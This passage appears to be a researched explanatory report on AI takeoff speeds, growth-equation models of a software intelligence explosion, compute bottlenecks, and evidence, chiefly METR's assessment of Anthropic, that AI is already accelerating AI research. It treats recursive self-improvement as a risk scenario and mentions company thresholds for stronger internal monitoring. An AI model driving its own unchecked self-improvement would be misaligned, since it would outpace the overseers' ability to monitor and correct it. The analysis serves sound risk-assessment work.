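His new forecast also fits badly with his old definition. World output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, output would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast. It could still count as slow if factories, laws and construction slowed the economic transformation for several years.

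That delay between capable AI and its effects on the world is now the main subject of disagreement. Cotra suggests in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect artificial general intelligence soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes asking how many times faster fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would progress, compared with the old human pace, once AI could do all of their intellectual work.

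Others doubt that the steep part is so close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo spoke with the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even 20% is high enough for the world to need a plan.

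## When would automated AI research lead to an intelligence explosion?

The odds of an intelligence explosion depend on more than how soon AI can do AI research. Economists who have modelled automated AI research find that progress could slow down even if AI did all of it. Good had earlier written that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

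Most of their models describe a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms alone while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

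### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain technological growth in general. Applied to AI, it is:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ*

Here *A* is software quality, for example how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the percentage growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

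As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with a constant times *A*, and dividing both sides by *A*, gives the percentage growth rate:

*(dA/dt) ÷ A = c A^(λ−β)*

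If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as *A* grows, because the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and λ − β is 0.5, each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality. If λ − β is 0.1, this happens after about 90 months. If it is −0.1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

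| λ − β | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | First ten doublings together (months) | Growth becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 20 | 20.5 months |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 45 | 90 months |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 | Never |
| −0.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 84 | Never |

The speed of early growth changes only gradually as λ − β passes zero. The first five doublings take 26 months when λ − β is 0.1 and 35 months when it is −0.1, and an observer would struggle to tell which path they were on. An explosion would leave little time to react only if λ were well above β.

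Bostrom's example of an AI that overtakes its human developers is a special case of this equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0. He assumed that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find. The newer models don't fix either value, so researchers can try to measure both.

### Why the curve has to stop

Nobody expects software quality to become infinite, because some problems have to be solved one after another and chips have a maximum speed. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

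*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that growth of this kind in nature usually levels off into an S-shape long before the point where it would become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists several ceilings that an AI might hit, such as the best performance possible with neural networks or with the available training data. Some of these could be far below the limits of intelligence. But he also points out that ability could grow enormously even if the equation fits for only a short time.

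Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how the acceleration would end. He compares how much each gain in ability boosts later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next gain. Progress feeds on itself while the ratio of the first to the second is above one. In his main scenario, the added difficulty is 2 ÷ (1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction of the way to the limit. If the boost stays at 3, the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to one when *x* reaches a third. With no delay in the loop, progress would be fastest at that point and then slow down. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model a real explosion could end well short of the limit.

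### Davidson's simulation

Davidson built an early detailed simulation of the whole process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His estimate of three years from 20% to full automation comes from this simulation.

In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used in training. Davidson's central assumption was that AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every task as to do 20% of them. If effective compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, as he and Cotra expected before automation, crossing that gap would take about seven years. In the model it takes about three, because companies spend more on chips as AI becomes more useful, and AI helps to design better chips and algorithms.

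The result depends mainly on the size of the gap, meaning how much more compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. If it needed only 100 times as much, the seven years would become three and a half, even without any feedback. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap, because it concerns systems that don't yet exist.

### How large are the returns to research?

The ratio λ ÷ β, which researchers call *r*, determines whether fully automated research would accelerate. When research effort and software quality have both been growing steadily, *r* is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples software quality, which provides four times as many AI researchers for the next round. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises quality by only 41%, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

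Davidson and Daniel Eth used this measure in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They assumed AI already did all AI research and asked what would happen next if the number of chips stayed fixed. For several areas of software, they compared how fast efficiency had doubled with how fast research effort had grown, and found returns of about 1 to 4.

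Other papers have made similar estimates. Erdil and his colleagues studied computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). In a second Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate on computer vision. Tadepalli collects the results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

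| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend below it. The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Chips became much more plentiful over the same years, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better ideas may have come from extra computing. If so, the true return with a fixed stock of chips would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial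 training, and counting these would make the return higher.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if these estimates were right. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They started from the recent pace, at which better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given ability every 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

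A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, *r* would not change, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

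The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. Davidson and Houlden include a jump, assuming that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a central value of 8. They also assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates before reaching its limits. They guessed that an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Those odds depend on *r*, and also on the initial jump and the distance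 to the limits, both of which they had to guess.

### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, which takes chips, but the growth equation treats research as pure thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training runs of its models took only 10%. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same chips, most might spend their time waiting for results.

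Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of researchers and computing changed as their relative prices changed. If a company shifts heavily towards whichever gets cheaper, one can probably substitute for the other. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution. More researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but the shortage eventually limits progress if it is below 1.

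Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing by the total available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would allow an explosion. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and measured computing by how many experiments of that size a company could run. This gave an elasticity of about zero, which would prevent an explosion. The choice of measure matters because a company could get ten times as many chips while its largest model also came to need ten times as much computing to train. Its research computing would then have grown tenfold by the first measure and not at all by the second.

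The disagreement is therefore about how small experiments can be and still be informative about the largest models. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some improvements make a big difference only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains over older designs with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little. If most discoveries are like this, progress will stall without new chips.

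Cunningham and colleagues point out that past discoveries may be a poor guide here. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for ideas that work with a fixed supply. They suggest an experiment that could help settle the question, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compares their progress. It would be expensive, but data from four companies over ten years can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two answers is right.

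### How long does one round of improvement take?

In the growth equation, improvement is also continuous, so every gain in software immediately produces more research. In practice, a company may have to train a new model first, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

Ord calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so software quality can't become infinite by a fixed date, however fast the gains grow. Infinite quality by a fixed date would require the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

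A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but not a very fast takeoff. If λ − β is 0.5, software quality is doubling in about two months by the fourth doubling, which is shorter than a three-month training run. To stay on the curve, each new model would have to be more than twice as good as the last, and later ones would need even larger improvements, which a minimum generation time doesn't make impossible.

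Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would improve the software by the same percentage. In that case, growth would speed up while automation was shortening the rounds, hold at a fast but constant percentage rate once they could get no shorter, and taper off as the software approached its limits. For example, if each round doubled software quality and automation cut a round from a year to three months, growth would rise from twofold to sixteenfold a year and stay there until the limits began to matter.

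Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delay. In his model, extra chips and staff can speed up a self-amplifying loop only to a certain point, after which the length of the development cycle limits its speed. If each cycle takes six months and multiplies a small gain by 1.5, the gain takes at least ten months to double. With a three-month cycle, it takes at least five.

Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by training more efficiently so that they reach the same ability sooner. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training early can't also use it to train a better model in the original time. Ord expects very fast loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Nobody has direct evidence of how short a useful cycle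 could become.

### What if AI can do only part of the research?

The Forethought papers begin with AI that can do all AI research. Before then, progress may depend on the tasks that still need people. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so that doing a huge amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research capacity can't exceed:

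*L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))*

*L* is what the human researchers could do alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, meaning that no task can replace another, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and the maximum is ten times *L*. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the maximum is about 370 times *L*.

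Partial automation could therefore speed up research enormously, but research would still run into a limit unless AI kept taking over more tasks. An explosion doesn't strictly require full automation, but it does require the human share of tasks to shrink fast enough. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which models both chips and software.

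Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of research that requires people is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and he infers the mix of short and long tasks in research from 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people doing. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people.

This is probably too optimistic, because METR's tasks leave out the messier parts of research, which AI systems with longer horizons might not automate at all. Tadepalli allows for some of this uncertainty, and at the low end of his range each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work.

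Cunningham and colleagues show how an intelligence explosion could instead be a short burst of progress if AI can't help improve part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI can help improve only one of them. Progress might look explosive for a while, but even if that step eventually needed no computing, the whole process would be only twice as efficient.

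### More researchers or better ones?

When *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. A company could run ten times as many copies of a mediocre researcher and still not get the ideas of a very good one. Tadepalli uses Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, to make the same point. The usual equation implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

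Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and become able to do new ones, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. If AI doesn't gain new abilities, the work humans still have to do limits progress. If it gains them without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow. For each condition he calculates a return like *r*, which has to be above 1.

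| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| New abilities | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold when Tadepalli draws each uncertain number from a range that covers the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out companies' need for chips to run experiments and training, which could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

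Whether the simulations produce an intelligence explosion depends mostly on how fast AI systems are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

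Small changes in the other inputs can still push the central estimate below 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, including computing, tripled each year. With their figure, his efficiency return would fall to 0.84, and the loop would fade.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

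All the estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI took over most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI is already improving research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity.

They multiply three numbers that describe one cycle of the loop. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much ability rises as algorithms improve. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third is how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

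They then compare this with what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, well short of 15%. The staff's estimate is probably too high, and if AI only doubled their productivity, the gain was about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

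The 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, but the condition depends on the effect of the most recent improvements. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. So the same data are compatible with a loop that had already become strong enough. The return to research may also no longer be 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster and algorithms aren't improving correspondingly faster, the return is lower and each ECI point would need to add more than 15%.

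Chan and colleagues cite this work when they write that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. They find a "coherent pathway" to an explosion and call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed this judgement alongside prominent critics of rapid AI development. But the paper relies largely on the same estimates of *r* and the same compute study as earlier work, so their agreement adds little new evidence about whether λ exceeds β.

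Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms run faster. An AI could become far better than people at these tasks and use that skill to improve itself, while improving only slowly at running a business or planning a clinical trial.

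## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much AI already helps with AI research. Published estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure four different things: the time AI saves on a task, a researcher's output, the share of the work AI does, and how fast a whole laboratory improves its models.

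Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. AI then makes her coding four times as fast, and might write 90% of her code. She saves 75% of the time on each coding task, but a week's work still takes 62.5% as long as before, so her output rises only 1.6-fold. Now suppose all her colleagues gain as much, but duplicated effort and scarce chips mean that doubling research effort makes progress only 41% faster. The laboratory then speeds up by about 26%. All four figures (90%, 75%, 1.6-fold and 26%) correctly describe the same change, but quoting the 90% or the 75% as "the speed-up" greatly exaggerates it.

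### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known evidence on whether AI saves time is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

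The developers used the tools of early 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date. Their misjudgment of how AI affected their speed still matters, because many later figures rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. One reason for the slowdown may be that AI code looked more finished than it was, leaving developers to find and fix the problems. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the trial, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

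METR began a second trial that August, paying 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones $50 an hour. Newer models seemed to speed developers up, according to METR's progress report (2026). But by February 2026 METR no longer trusted the method. So many programmers relied on AI that the trial was losing the people and tasks AI helped most, and METR (2026) warned that the true speed-up for these could be much higher. For example, suppose AI made half of all tasks four times as fast and didn't affect the rest. If developers kept the first half out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, the trial would find no speed-up.

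A trial of this kind works best while people are still willing to work without AI. METR is changing the design, but a fair comparison group will be harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

### What the companies report

AI companies mostly publish figures on the share of work that AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure.

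The share of projects led by AI can rise without AI replacing people, or even making research much faster. Suppose a team has people leading 100 projects, then lets Claude try 35 long shots that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but people lead as many as before. How much faster the team progresses depends on whether any of the long shots work.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A company could count the tasks where people intervened as AI work, even though they needed a researcher's attention.

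A researcher's total output is harder to measure. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to infer it from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

A simple version of the reasoning uses a standard economic formula, in which research combines code with other work and people do more of whatever becomes cheaper. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives

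*8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

times as much research. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the amount of other work hasn't changed. The result also depends on a line of AI code being worth as much as a line written by a person, which Kwa assumed. If AI takes four lines to do what a person did in one, the useful amount of code has only doubled, and the gain in research falls to 1.4-fold. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

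Anthropic's staff give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to that survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

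The twelvefold figure is also hard to reconcile with the company's progress. If everyone produced 12 times as much but the company improved its models only twice as fast, each doubling of output would speed up progress by just 21%. Extreme shortages of chips could cause this, but a simpler explanation is that people are thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

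The most detailed evidence on a whole laboratory's pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data they saw, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents.

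The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October.

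The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the central figure, but some disagreed.

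METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months, including shortages of data, chips for training or experiments, and new algorithmic ideas. It found no clear bottleneck, but it was not confident because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

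Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

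The redactions may well be justified, but they weaken the public case. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. These are good safeguards against bias, but they can't replace having a second group of researchers examine the same data. A second group could interpret it differently, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

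The exact figure matters because Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one, by which point it planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

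METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but says these models might already have crossed the threshold. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Anthropic later said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The AECI trend alone could not have settled this, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waits for clear proof that it has crossed such a threshold will probably find out late.

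### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

A laboratory can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If a laboratory doubles its pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI is then multiplying its speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. Other assumptions give quite different results.

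| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% of the increase | Speed-up from AI if it caused 50% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 times | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 times | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 times | 2.14 | 1.50 |

METR could publish only part of its reasoning for the 80%. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that any of these could have sustained it for a year. Its interviews also suggested that AI was a cause. One researcher said promising directions had come about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described early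 signs of it doing so.

The timing is weaker evidence for METR's explanation than it first appears. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code unaided for hours. But an AI tool can affect a model's test scores only after researchers have used the tool to make discoveries and trained a new model with those discoveries. dprkay's Shortform (2026), which replots METR's chart, predicts a reasonably long delay between a model's release and its effects on later models. If so, something else must have caused the first part of the acceleration. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to the most recent period.

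Greater spending could be one of those causes. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have made rising inputs a central objection to claims that AI is accelerating its own development. METR's finding on training compute answers only part of this objection, because a laboratory also spends money on staff, experiments and the chips that run its AI agents. Spending on agents is especially hard to classify, because if a company spends ten times as much on them and its research goes faster, the gain comes from both AI and higher spending. This distinction doesn't affect the company's current pace, but it matters a great deal for whether acceleration can continue with a fixed stock of chips.

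METR saw the figures on staff numbers and agent spending, so it could account for both. Its team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, said the assessment showed he had been seriously wrong.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

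Comparing Anthropic with its rivals raises a different possibility. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

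On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, possibly for the same reason. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic may simply have learned to use reasoning training at large scale a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument, finding strong evidence that reasoning models drove an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability.

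This seems to be the most serious challenge to METR's explanation. METR argues that a breakthrough could not have kept progress fast for so long, but that doesn't answer the challenge, because OpenAI's faster pace has also lasted since 2024. METR's comparison with other developers also fits the catching-up explanation. The acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included those developers' models. METR gave two possible reasons for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

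METR was in a good position to test the idea because it saw data on reinforcement learning and on how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training. Those data should show whether Anthropic greatly expanded its reasoning training in late 2025, but the public can't see them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the comparison with other companies. By Rodriguez's account, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. His conclusion makes the acceleration more credible but does less to establish what caused it.

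Ord raised a related objection, that part of the rise was a one-time gain from the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview. If AECI rose by 29 points in a year, compared with an earlier rate of 15, and eight of the 29 came from the larger run, the remaining 21 are only 1.4 times the earlier rate, which is the figure Ord reached. This is compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster, because compute may follow a steady trend over several years but arrive in large steps. A one-year window that contains such a step will show unusually fast progress.

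The replotted chart in dprkay's thread shows a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The public models alone might be consistent with a one-time jump and a return to the old rate, but the unreleased ones are not. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of new points suggests, but the later growth still looks faster than before.

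The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that test scores were just the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. People who trust METR's judgement therefore have reason to put the acceleration closer to 2 than to 1.4, but the published data alone give little reason to prefer either figure.

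### Do the gains carry over to real research?

AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR's twofold figure applies only to such tasks. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's own research tasks, which suggests that progress on ordinary research work is much less impressive. In his earlier essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interpreted the results up to then as flat.

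He uses little data from Anthropic because he thinks it has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. His argument and METR's therefore mostly concern different companies, as well as different kinds of work. Both could be right, because Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on well-specified problems while OpenAI's agents make slow progress on real projects.

Another limitation is that Naam's data measure what agents can finish reliably, not how much they speed up research. METR was told that Anthropic's gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and an unreliable agent can still help a researcher who can check its work quickly. Low reliability is a much bigger problem for the claim that AI will soon run research by itself, since nobody would be there to discard the failures. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of full automation in 2027, but a weak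 reason to doubt that AI is already making researchers faster.

Benchmarks could also understate progress. Many of Anthropic's tests are close to saturated, with the best models already getting nearly everything right. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't been rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index built from tests like these could miss some of the most important gains. METR lists saturation among the limits of its estimate, along with the chance that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration.

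The published evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, probably by between a fifth and three-quarters. It doesn't support a more exact figure and shouldn't be applied to the whole industry, because METR studied only one company, relied publicly on an index of easily checked tasks, and gave a cause for the speedup that outsiders have good reasons to dispute. The next year of data should help identify the cause. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its progress should stay near its present rate, and OpenAI's should not speed up again. If AI is responsible for most of the gain, progress at both companies should keep accelerating as their models improve, unless they run short of chips.

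## Would rapid AI progress mean explosive economic growth?

AI research could accelerate sharply while the economy keeps growing at its usual few percent a year. An intelligence explosion requires AI to be good at improving AI, which it could be without being good at nursing or farming, or being used in those trades. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. If a lack of training data, for example, held back the broad ones, algorithms could improve faster and faster without a similar acceleration in output.

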